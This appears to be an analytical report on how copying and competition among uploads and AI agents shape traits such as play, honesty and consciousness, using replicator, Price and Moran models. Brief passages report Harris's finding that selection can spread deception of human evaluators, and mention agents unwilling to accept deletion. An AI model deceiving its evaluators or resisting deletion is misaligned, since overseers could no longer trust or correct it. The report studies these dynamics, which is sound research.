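# How competitive selection affects the persistence of value-laden traits in digital populations

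## Digital populations and the conditions for selection

A digital population is a group of software agents that people, firms or the agents themselves can copy. Some members may one day be uploads, also known as emulations or ems, which are working software models of particular human brains. Others, including the language-model agents now in commercial use, are engineered agents, which programmers design or train without copying anyone's brain. If some agents multiply faster than others, the traits of the faster ones become more common, whether or not anyone values those traits. The question is how such competition would affect consciousness, play, leisure, honesty and concern for others.

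Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap copying would make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, because a labour market full of uploads would favour those who accept copying and low wages. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether the winners of such a contest would still be conscious, or would ever do anything for fun. By 2026 researchers were studying selection among AI agents with proofs and experiments. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) modelled programs that write their own successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates beliefs passing from one generation of models to the next. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents go bankrupt and replaced them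 with altered copies of profitable ones. Lo and Zhao (2026) compared the speed of natural selection with that of learning and self-directed search in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied how selection among copies affects an agent's choice between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct.

### Uploads and engineered agents

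In Bostrom's description, technicians would make an upload by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and using software to map the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. With good models of how the parts behave, a powerful enough computer could then simulate the whole brain. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which programmers can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in. An upload would therefore start out with the motives and habits of a particular person. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain.

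An engineered agent has no such starting point, and its makers have much more room to choose what it wants. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a digital mind could want someone to press a particular red button at least once, and be permanently satisfied after that.

Both kinds would reproduce far faster than organisms. A human takes nine months to gestate and about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while a copy of an adult upload is immediately an adult with the original's professional training. Bostrom estimated that an upload population could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single agent becomes 1,024 agents in ten days and more than a billion in thirty, provided that someone supplies the computers. Hanson expected the population to grow only as fast as factories could produce hardware and somebody would pay for it. Deletion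 is just as quick. Shulman and Bostrom note that an operator could erase an old mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same machine.

Copying can also be exact, producing two identical minds that then diverge as their experiences differ. Bostrom suggests checking several times that a copy matches the original before running it. The copy inherits everything the original has learned, with no shuffling of genes and no childhood in which to pick up other people's ideas. Hanson concluded that values would pass from upload to copy much more reliably than from parent to child.

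Deliberate redesign has the opposite effect. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas Harris points out that an advanced AI may, in a single generation, design a successor that has little in common with it. A modest version of this already exists in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Lo and Zhao discuss. Its agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Early uploads would be harder to redesign in Hanson's scenario, which assumes that nobody understands the brain above the level of its small units. Hanson allowed that crude methods, something like psychoactive drugs, might change uploads' values faster, but he suspected that ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to make such methods unnecessary. Bostrom imagined a later stage in which uploads buy and exchange whole mental modules.

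Brennan and colleagues use the word "lineage" for a population of copies of one agent. Because agents can be redesigned, this report uses the word more broadly, to mean an agent together with all its copies and successors, including altered ones. A lineage in this sense can thrive even as it loses a trait its founder had.

### Value-laden traits and what they cost

A value-laden trait is a heritable feature whose presence matters morally or which people prize for its own sake. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting among the things people enjoy for their own sake. Consciousness, honesty, concern for others and unwillingness to accept deletion are also value-laden. These traits would disadvantage an agent in different ways, if at all.

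An agent that spends a tenth of its running time on leisure, such as games, has only nine tenths left to earn money for new copies, so it can afford fewer of them unless the leisure makes it better at its work. That might happen, and Hanson counts "leisure" (his quotation marks) among the investments that could bring a lineage a financial return.

Consciousness may use computation, but nobody knows whether a conscious process needs more steps than an unconscious one with the same output. If a conscious process needs no more steps, or if some useful ability depends on consciousness, there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate it.

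Honesty and refusals are a competitive disadvantage because they mean forgoing opportunities. Harris shows that evolution in his model selects for both capability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness beyond what its real capability contributes. An upload that dislikes copying forgoes copies of itself, and one that dreads deletion turns down ventures in which a copy could earn a great deal but would more likely run out of money and lose its hardware.

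The disadvantages of these traits depend on what the environment rewards. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards only finished tasks, each copy that stops to follow a rule of conduct slows its lineage's growth. But if the environment later changes so that it sometimes rewards following the rule instead, a lineage whose copies only finish tasks dies out in the first generation when that happens.

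### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. His later wording requires only that the varying traits be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains the advantage of this change. If tall parents have more children, and children take after their parents in height, average height rises in the next generation even if height no longer affects the number of children by then. The conditions are usually shortened to variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

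The conditions for selection do not require genes, or even life. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve whether inheritance ran through Mendelian genes, the cell's cytoplasm or culture. He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules with occasional mistakes. Ordinary RNA and a mutant both doubled in 1.0 minute without an inhibiting chemical, but with it the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will change in proportion if they divide at different speeds.

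A population of uploads would meet the condition of variation once it included copies of two different people. People differ in how much they enjoy work, fear death or like the idea of having a double, and exact copying would preserve these differences. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people now alive would upload, make many copies and give up leisure if doing so raised their fitness. A population descended from a single scan would start without variation, but its members would soon begin to differ as they had different experiences.

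According to Godfrey-Smith, heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen members of the two generations. A new digital copy easily meets this requirement. Copies can diverge later, and Hanson expected this slow change of values with age and circumstance to determine the speed of evolution once the most extreme founders had spread.

Differential reproduction depends more on institutions. Uploads would differ in whether they want copies and can pay for them, but the law might forbid copying. If every upload made the same number of copies on the same schedule and faced the same risk of deletion, there would be no selection among them. The schedule matters even when the number of copies is the same. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. At those rates, a single A has 1,024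 descendants after ten days and a single B has 32.

Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies. Copies are the natural unit for Lewontin's conditions, but other work counts the resources that a type controls, and Harris defines a program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. These measures can give different results for a while. Hanson expected that uploads who copy themselves wildly, because they like having many copies, would gain in numbers in the short term but later lose out in both numbers and wealth.

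### Selection, chance and design

A trait can spread without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version of their market with twenty agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones, so nothing an agent did affected its survival. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained. Biologists call such random change drift. The agents' arithmetic accuracy also rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, but the experimenters could not rule out a bias in the rewording itself. Without a neutral run for comparison, an observer could easily mistake either change for an effect of selection.

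Redesign needs separating from selection too, and the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, does so:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

The left side is the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next. On the right, w is an agent's fitness divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its average offspring. The covariance term gives the effect of selection. The other term, the fitness-weighted average of Δz, gives the effect of everything that changes the trait between parent and offspring, including deliberate redesign.

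In a hypothetical population, half the agents play (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). In each generation, every player leaves one copy and every non-player leaves three. The covariance is −0.25, and with faithful copying the players' share falls from a half to a quarter. If designers restore play in one third of the non-players' copies, the second term becomes +0.25 and the share stays at a half. The population has variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but it does not change as long as the designers repeat the repair every generation. Godfrey-Smith discusses similar counterexamples and takes the three conditions to be sufficient for change only if other things are equal.

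On his account, the theory can still apply to populations shaped by deliberate design or human choice. Darwinian evolution can work on variation that is directed and even adaptive, though selection may then explain less of the result. He also holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Others dispute how far the comparison holds for engineered agents.

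### Fitness and worth

A type's fitness is how fast it multiplies in a given environment. In Bostrom's example, a pathogen that kills every mammal has proved fitter than the mammals, but we need not consider the outcome good. He adds that a society's structure partly defines which types are fit, so changing its rules to protect a valued trait is not "helping the weak and unfit".

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways in which eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and intrinsically valuable activities, could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. Or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of all agents or of all resources shrinks towards nothing. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. Someone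 who cares only that some conscious and playful beings survive will find it much less alarming.

### Human preferences out of equilibrium

Bostrom thinks the survival of love, art and leisure through a long history of competition is a weak reason to expect them to survive more of it. He describes human nature as being in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human dispositions do not maximize fitness in the present environment. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm, or as many eggs, as clinics would take, but hardly anyone does, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Evolution left people with desires for sex and for raising children, which used to be enough to produce large families, but contraception has since weakened the link between those desires and family size.

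If technology and social organization stayed as they are, he expects that people would eventually evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control, unless a culture with the same effect spread first. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, averaged about nine children per woman. Hanson used them as an example of a small minority that could eventually dominate a population.

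Selection has barely had time to act on modern tastes because human generations are long. By Hanson's count, the few centuries of rising wealth that people take as normal amount to about a dozen generations, and the world has changed too fast over that time for selection to catch up. An upload population that doubled daily would go through a dozen doublings in under two weeks. The existence of a taste for small families or long holidays today therefore shows little about whether it would last in such a population.

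The argument is not a forecast that such tastes would disappear. Bostrom notes that disequilibrium cannot explain dancing and joking, since people in the Pleistocene already did many such "useless" things, and he considers whether these activities signaled fitness or status. Traits that once helped their bearers might do so again. The argument also assumes that selection among uploads would outpace changes in their surroundings. Hanson claimed only that the two speeds could become comparable, and an economy run by fast uploads might change so quickly that their values never reached an equilibrium.

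## How a difference in growth changes population shares

Suppose a digital population contains two types of agent, A and B, which multiply at steady rates r_A and r_B. If A grows faster, its share of the population rises at a speed that depends only on the difference between the two rates, called the selection coefficient, s = r_A − r_B. Fitness here means a type's growth rate in copies, but the same formulas hold for computers, money or anything else that a type accumulates at a steady rate.

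### The replicator equation

Let x be A's share of the population. The population as a whole grows at the average rate r̄ = x r_A + (1 − x) r_B, and A's share changes according to how far A's own rate exceeds that average, so dx/dt = x(r_A − r̄). Substituting for r̄ gives r_A − r̄ = s(1 − x), and therefore

dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

This is the replicator equation for two types. The product x(1 − x) is tiny when A is rare and largest when A makes up half the population. With s = 0.01 per generation, A gains a quarter of a percentage point per generation when it makes up half the population. When only one agent in a million is of type A, A gains about one hundred-millionth of the population per generation.

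It is easier to work with A's odds, x/(1 − x), which are simply the number of A agents divided by the number of B agents. Since both numbers grow exponentially, their ratio does too, and its logarithm rises in a straight line from the starting share x₀:

ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] + s t

The log odds rise by s in every unit of time, so they form a straight line when plotted against time, while the share follows an S-shaped curve. Epidemiologists use the slope of this line to measure how fast a new virus variant is gaining on older ones. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) describes the slope as the difference between the exponential growth rates of the new and old strains. In an example from *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, which describes tools for tracking coronavirus variants, a variant with s = 0.1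 per day goes from a 10% share to a 90% share in 44 days.

A variant that starts as one agent in a million has log odds of about −13.8, and it reaches half the population when its log odds reach zero. With s = 0.01 per generation, this takes about 1,380 generations, or about 26 years if a generation lasts a week. With s = 0.1, it takes a tenth as long.

| Share reached, from one in a million | Generations at s = 0.01 | Years, at a week per generation | Generations at s = 0.1 |
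|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 18 | 92 |
| 50% | 1,380 | 26 | 138 |
| 99% | 1,840 | 35 | 184 |

The variant makes up less than 1% of the population for two thirds of the time it takes to reach half, so an observer who looked only at shares might see no cause for concern. The starting share matters much less than s. A variant that began ten times as common would reach half only 230 generations sooner. At 25 years per human generation, 1,380 generations would take about 34,500 years.

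The unit of time matters, because an s of 0.01 per weekly generation is about 0.52 per year. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, also warns against dividing one growth rate by the other instead of subtracting, as experimenters commonly do. If B grows at 2% a year and A at 3%, dividing gives A a 50% advantage. If they grow at 52% and 53%, it gives A an advantage of about 2%. But s is 0.01 per year in both cases, and A's share rises equally fast.

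With more than two types, a type's share grows when its fitness is above the current average and shrinks when it is below. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, shows that this average rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, and stops rising only when the fittest type has taken over. A type's share can therefore grow for a long time before it shrinks. Suppose that 98.9% of a population grows at 1% a year, 1% of it at 2%, and 0.1% at 3%. The middle type's share climbs from 1% to about 14% over the first 345 years and then falls towards zero. In the same way, a lineage whose members take a little leisure could gain share for centuries if most of its early rivals take more, and then lose it to lineages that take less.

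### The Price equation

The replicator equation describes types that copy themselves faithfully. The Price equation also covers traits that vary by degree, and copies that differ from their originals. To derive it, give each agent i a fraction q_i of the population, a trait value z_i and a relative fitness w_i. In the next generation its copies make up a fraction q_i w_i and have the average trait value z_i + Δz_i. Subtracting the old average of z from the new one leaves

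Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance, or selection term, is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The other term, the same fitness-weighted average as before, is the transmission term. According to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, the equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes, and a type's population share is the trait average when z = 1 for agents of that type and z = 0 for all others.

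Suppose half the agents play and have a fitness of 0.9, and the other half don't play and have a fitness of 1.1. The average of wz is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the average of z is 0.5, and the average fitness is 1, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. If copying is faithful, one round cuts the players' share from 50% to 45%. Each round multiplies the ratio of players to non-players by 0.9/1.1, so after ten rounds players make up about 12% of the population.

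Biased transmission could cancel this even without designers like those in the earlier example. Non-players produce 55% of the copies in the first round. If one in eleven of those copies takes up play, perhaps because games are easy to learn from other agents, the transmission term is +0.05 and the players' share stays at a half. If the bias were weaker, so that one in a hundred of the non-players' copies took up play each round, and no player's copy gave it up, the players' share would fall until it settled at 5.5%.

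Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction. It follows from the definitions of w and z, so it holds for any population. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win its next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation likewise provides a general definition of selection. Forecasting how much play will remain in a digital population would still require a separate theory of how much play reduces an agent's growth and how faithfully agents pass it on.

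### Correlated response

The covariance in the Price equation does not show why players leave fewer copies. Play might take up working time, or it might have no effect on output and the people whose scans founded the playful lineages might have been slow workers. The share of players falls in both cases. Biologists call a change in one trait that results from selection on another a correlated response.

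The standard formula for it is Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, which *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies to a plant. The vector β gives the strength of selection acting directly on each trait. The matrix G contains the heritable variance of each trait and the covariances between traits. For play (p) and working speed (v), the change in play is

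Δp = G_pp β_p + G_pv β_v

If play itself has no effect on fitness, β_p is zero, and so is the first product. But if G_pv is −0.5, so that playful agents tend to work slowly, and β_v is 0.1, average play still falls by 0.05 each generation.

Selecting on one trait can change a related trait more than selecting on the related trait directly. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts how much several measures of damage would change if breeders selected on each one. Selecting on one measure of ear damage would change a second measure by 0.760 genetic standard deviations, compared with 0.658 if breeders selected on the second measure itself. This can happen when the two traits are closely related and breeders can select more accurately or more strongly on the first.

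The effect could be extreme among uploads, because copying a whole mind copies all its traits together. Suppose technicians scan 100 people, ten of whom love music, and the person whose copies earn the most happens to be one of the ten. As her lineage takes over, the share of music lovers rises from 10% to nearly 100%, although loving music did not affect anyone's fitness. If the best earner had been indifferent to music, the love of it would have nearly vanished. Sexual reproduction would gradually break up such accidental associations by reshuffling genes, but exact copying preserves them. So a valued trait could disappear from a digital population even if it did not reduce fitness.

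Deception spreads for a different reason in Harris's model. He assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently, and that each trait increases the resources humans allocate to a program. Humans therefore reward deception directly, and if they stopped, selection for capability would not make it spread, however strong that selection was. If the two traits were linked, selection for capability might still spread deception after the direct reward ended.

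### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom describes two ways of being outcompeted, extinction and a shrinking share of the population. The replicator equation can't be used to distinguish them because it contains only the difference between growth rates.

If two types grow continuously at 2% and 3% a year for 1,000 years, the slower type multiplies about 500 million times and the faster one about 11 trillion times. The ratio of slower to faster agents therefore falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value. If the two types began with equal numbers, the slower type ends up with less than 0.005% of the population, even if it never lost an agent to the faster type.

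If the rates are instead −0.5% and +0.5%, the difference is still one percentage point and the shares follow exactly the same path, but a million agents of the slower type shrink to about 6,700. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (2009) notes more generally that adding the same function of total population size to every type's growth rate leaves the equation for the shares unchanged. Harris proves that a lineage "dies out" in the sense that its population share tends to zero, which is compatible with either of Bostrom's outcomes.

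### What finite resources change

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. Bostrom points out that even if colonists spread in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they controlled would grow only about as fast as the square of time. The fate of the slower-growing type then depends on how scarcity slows everyone's growth.

Agents might own their computers and keep them indefinitely, and growth might end once nobody can find more computers. Growth ends this way in the logistic model in *How to explore replicator equations?* (2008), which multiplies every type's growth rate by 1 − N/K, where N is the current population and K is the largest population the resources can support. As N approaches K, all the growth rates approach zero, and so does the difference between them. Chevin finds the same result when two types have the same maximum population size. If the types that grew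 at 2% and 3% start with equal populations and the total can grow a thousandfold, the slower type's share falls from 50% to about 7.5% and then stays there.

Alternatively, computers might keep passing from one type to the other. Krug derives the replicator equation from a population of constant size. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and a randomly chosen individual dies. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, copies of profitable agents likewise replaced bankrupt ones. Under these rules s stays the same when growth stops, and one type can gain computers only if the other loses them. If two types began with half a million computers each, the slower one would have about 45 left by the time its odds had fallen to 1/22,000, and chance could easily eliminate it.

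Slow growth in total resources only delays the slower-growing type's decline. Suppose that total resources grow with the square of time, that the two types begin with equal shares, and that turnover keeps the difference in their growth rates, s, at 0.01 per year. The slower type's share falls from the start, but its holdings increase for about 220 years before declining towards zero.

Bostrom objects to a falling share because faster agents use up resources that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. This objection applies even if ownership is permanent. In the example with room for a thousandfold increase, the slower type would have filled all the room if it had been alone. Instead it ends up with 7.5%, even though it multiplied about 150 times and nothing was taken from it. Bostrom allows that strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, and that these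 agents might claim some new territory, but he expects their more efficient rivals to reach the rest first. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could prevent expropriation in the long run.

Bostrom's argument is about quantities, though, and a smaller share does not always mean a smaller quantity. His goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep that total above zero, and he accepts that other agents could be beneficial on balance if they increased it. His example is robots that own property but feel nothing. If such robots expanded the economy tenfold while the eudaemonic share fell from 100% to 20%, eudaemonic agents would have twice as much as before. In the 2% and 3% example, the falling share does not make the slower type worse off as long as both have room to keep growing. On Bostrom's view, the slower type loses when the faster type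 takes something that the slower type would otherwise have had.

### Assumptions

The forecasts above assume constant fitness, a large and well-mixed population, faithful inheritance except where stated, and no coordination among the agents. The Price equation holds without these assumptions, but it only describes a change whose causes one has already measured.

Fitness is rarely constant. Blanquart and colleagues show that a virus variant that infects as many people as its rivals, but sooner, gains share while an epidemic is growing and loses share while it is shrinking. A lineage of agents that copied itself early and had short-lived members could lose share in the same way during a recession. Fitness may also depend on how common each type is, which *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) represents with a matrix of the effects that types have on one another.

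One type can also take over when the difference in growth varies over time. Harris proves that this happens if its long-run average growth factor stays above the other's. Even a disadvantage that fades away can drive a lineage's share toward zero. In one of his examples, a lineage has a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t, while its rival has a fitness of 1. By generation 1,000 the disadvantage is less than 0.1%, but the lineage has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size and its share keeps falling.

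The replicator equation applies only to large populations because it leaves out chance, which eliminates most new variants with a small advantage while they are still rare. The population must also be well mixed, because agents that serve separate markets, or run on hardware that outsiders cannot buy, do not compete for the same resources. The equation also assumes that traits are inherited faithfully, which may be reasonable for exact copies of uploads but is a poor assumption for agents that redesign their successors.

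The equations also leave out bargaining, alliances and lawmaking, and Harris's model likewise omits coalitions and strategic interaction. Real agents who saw their share falling by a predictable amount each year would have a reason to change the rules. At s = 0.01 per year, they would have several decades to try.

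## When a rare variant takes over and when it does not

Bostrom argues that if some agents choose a eudaemonic life and others maximize their fitness, the fitness-maximizers will prevail "even if they started out as a minority". He adds that perfect copying could stop new variants from appearing by accident, but it would not help if a few members of the original population already wanted to maximize their fitness, because their copies would multiply and eventually dominate.

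The claim follows from the replicator equation if the fitness-maximizers have a constant advantage, since a type that always grows faster takes over from any starting share above zero. But a rare variant can die out by chance before its advantage has much effect. It may also be at a disadvantage because it is rare, or do well in most generations and then die out in a bad one.

### Luck in a finite population

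The usual way to calculate the effect of luck is with the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. It models the constant-size population described earlier. At each step, one member is copied, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and one member chosen at random dies. Fitness means the rate of copying, and r is a newcomer's fitness divided by an incumbent's.

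The number of newcomers changes by at most one at each step, so it follows a random walk that ends either at zero or at N, the size of the whole population. Biologists call the probability of ending at N the fixation probability. Let T⁺ⱼ be the chance that the number of newcomers rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻ⱼ the chance that it falls to j − 1. For a single newcomer, *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* gives the fixation probability as

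ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ T⁻ⱼ/T⁺ⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to N − 1 and j from 1 to i. The number rises when a newcomer reproduces and an incumbent dies, which has a probability proportional to rj(N − j). It falls when an incumbent reproduces and a newcomer dies, which has a probability proportional to j(N − j). The ratio T⁻ⱼ/T⁺ⱼ is therefore 1/r whatever the value of j, the sum is a geometric series, and the formula becomes

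ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If r = 1, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. In a population of 1,000, a single copy of a neutral variant therefore has a 0.1% chance of taking over. With a relative fitness of 1.01 the chance is about 1%, and with 0.99 it is about 4 in 10 million. So a variant that copies itself 1% faster than the rest of the population still dies out about 99 times in 100, usually while it has only a few copies.

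Selection has even less influence in small populations. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market of twenty agents. In a population of that size, a neutral newcomer has a 5% chance of taking over, compared with 5.5% for one with a 1% advantage and 4.5% for one with a 1% disadvantage. A valued trait that puts its carriers at a disadvantage could therefore spread by luck, and a useful one could disappear.

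The picture changes when the newcomer starts with more than one copy. Starting from k copies, the probability is

ρₖ = (1 − 1/r^k) / (1 − 1/r^N)

With r = 1.01 and N = 1,000, starting with a hundred copies instead of one raises the probability of takeover from 1% to about 63%, and starting with three hundred raises it to 95%. A biological mutation normally appears in one individual, but an upload could pay for a hundred copies of itself before competing with anyone. A variant with a 1% chance of takeover that appears on a hundred separate occasions also has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

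Backups weaken the protection further. Bostrom expects uploads to keep copies in several places, which would make accidental death very rare. In the Moran process a lineage ends when its last running copy dies, but anyone who has a backup and can afford a computer can restart the lineage. Backups would also save eudaemonic agents from permanent extinction, though a stored mind is not part of the running population. If someone revived one copy of an agent with a relative fitness of 0.99 among 999 competitors, its chance of taking over would again be about 4 in 10 million.

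The Moran process makes other assumptions that may not hold for digital agents. One is a constant population size, which, as *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* explains, means that growth has already leveled off. Luck matters less in a growing population. If copies reproduce at rate b and die at rate d, a lineage founded by one copy has a 1 − d/b chance of surviving for as long as the growth continues. This chance is about 1% when births exceed deaths by 1%, as in the earlier example, but 50% when there are two births for every death.

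The model in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* also assumes that mutations are rare enough for each new variant to take over or die out before the next appears. If firms all released modified agents in the same week, this assumption would fail, and each new variant would have to beat the other new variants as well as the incumbents.

Bad luck is therefore much more likely to stop a single accidental mutant from displacing the incumbents than to stop the people Bostrom worries about, who would copy themselves deliberately and could try more than once.

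### Critical mass

Bostrom suggests that when uploads trade mental modules, those built to a common standard will be more productive because they work well together. The first agents to adopt a better standard would have nobody to use it with.

A simple coordination game captures the difficulty. Newcomers earn 5 when they deal with each other and 0 when they deal with incumbents, while incumbents earn 1 whomever they deal with. Fitness is now the growth rate of each type, which equals its average earnings. If newcomers make up a share x of the population and agents meet at random, a newcomer earns 5x on average and an incumbent earns 1. The replicator equation becomes

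dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 1)

The newcomers' share, x, grows if 5x is greater than 1, so their critical mass is 20%. At a share of 10% they earn 0.5, less than the incumbents' 1, and decline, even though an all-newcomer population would earn five times as much as an all-incumbent one. At 30% they earn 1.5 and take over.

The claim that fitness-maximizers win from a minority is ambiguous in this example because neither type is fitter in every population. Bostrom assumes that one type is fitter, but the newcomers are fitter only once they exceed 20% of the population. This doesn't necessarily help eudaemonic agents. They might be incumbents whose ways of working together keep out a ruthless newcomer, or newcomers who can't establish a more cooperative way of life among agents who don't share it.

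Newcomers can occasionally pass the critical mass by luck. To model the game as a Moran process, we can follow *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes* and give every agent a baseline fitness of 1 plus a fraction of its average earnings. If the fraction is a tenth and the population is 1,000, the fixation formula gives the following results.

| Newcomers at the start | Takeover with a constant 1% advantage | Takeover in the coordination game |
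|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7 in 10 million |
| 100 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 250 | 92% | 85% |
| 300 | 95% | 98% |

A variant that starts with a hundred copies is likely to take over when its advantage is constant, but it rarely does in the coordination game, where three hundred copies nearly always succeed. The need for a critical mass is therefore a serious obstacle for a lineage that has to grow from a few copies, but a much smaller one for a lineage that can buy enough copies to exceed the threshold.

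If earnings have only a tiny effect on fitness, the obstacle almost disappears. *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* describes the one-third rule, under which weak selection favours a newcomer if its critical mass is below a third of the population. "Favours" means only that a single newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral one. If the fraction in the example were a ten-thousandth instead of a tenth, the newcomer's chance of taking over would be about 0.103%, compared with 0.1% for a neutral one.

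The threshold also depends on agents meeting at random. If newcomers had 30% of their dealings with one another, they would earn 1.5 even when very rare, and would need no critical mass. Members of one lineage could probably arrange this by trading on a private network. Incumbents would be safer if newcomers had to do most of their business with strangers.

### Lasting mixtures and spreading defection

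A rare type may also do well only while it stays fairly rare. In the hawk-dove game, two agents compete for something worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and the winner gets 2 while the loser is injured and gets −10, so each averages −4.

In a population of doves, a rare hawk earns 2 while the doves earn 1, so hawks multiply. As they do, they meet each other more often. When hawks reach 20%, both types earn 0.8, and if the hawks' share rises any higher, they earn less than the doves. The mixture is therefore stable when the hawks' share equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. Doves survive, but there are fewer of them and each earns less than before.

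Backups could shift this balance because an agent that can restore itself after a defeat has less to lose by fighting. If backups reduced the harm of an injury from 10 to 2.5, the hawks' share would rise from 20% to 80%. If the harm were less than the value of the prize, hawks would take over completely.

*The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* notes that in a finite population without new mutations, every strategy must eventually take over or die out, so even a stable mixture cannot last forever. But in a large population, chance may take so long to overcome the pull back towards the mixture that its eventual end hardly matters.

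Bostrom's prediction holds in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever share of the population starts as defectors. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If cooperators make up a share y of the population, they earn 3y on average and defectors earn 4y + 1. Defectors always earn more, so even a single defector can start a takeover if chance doesn't eliminate it early.

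As the defectors spread, average earnings fall from 3 to 1. Krug's result that average fitness rises under selection does not apply here, because it assumes that each type's fitness is constant.

The outcome can change when agents meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. *Evolution reinforces cooperation* used a Moran process to study strategies for the repeated game, and strategies emerged that could recognize copies of themselves.

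In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, an agent's fitness was its total earnings against all the other agents in the population. New copies inherited no memory of earlier games, so they had to recognize each other from their play. Copies might also cooperate in a single encounter if they cared about one another.

*Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* classifies games between two types by comparing each type's chance of taking over from a single copy with the neutral chance, 1/N, where N is the population size. If both chances are below 1/N, whichever type is common tends to stay common, as in the coordination game when selection is strong. If both are above 1/N, each type can invade the other, as in the hawk-dove game. Selection consistently favours one type only when its chance is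 above 1/N and the other type's is below.

Bostrom allows an exception when agents can form alliances. In a war over resources, rival coalitions might offer eudaemonic agents good terms in return for their support, despite their lower efficiency. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, the eudaemonic members of the winning side might be safe for good.

### Committed minorities among language models

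In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention among language-model agents. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter of the alphabet as a name. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last few games and its score but isn't told that it belongs to a larger population. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten names settled on a single name, and with most models this took about 15 rounds or fewer.

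The experimenters used two names, Q and M, to test how firmly a group held its convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one name, then added committed agents that always used the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games succeeded again. For most of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

M was the "strong" name, meaning that groups reached it more often when they started without memories. The number of committed agents needed to overturn each name varied greatly between models.

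| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
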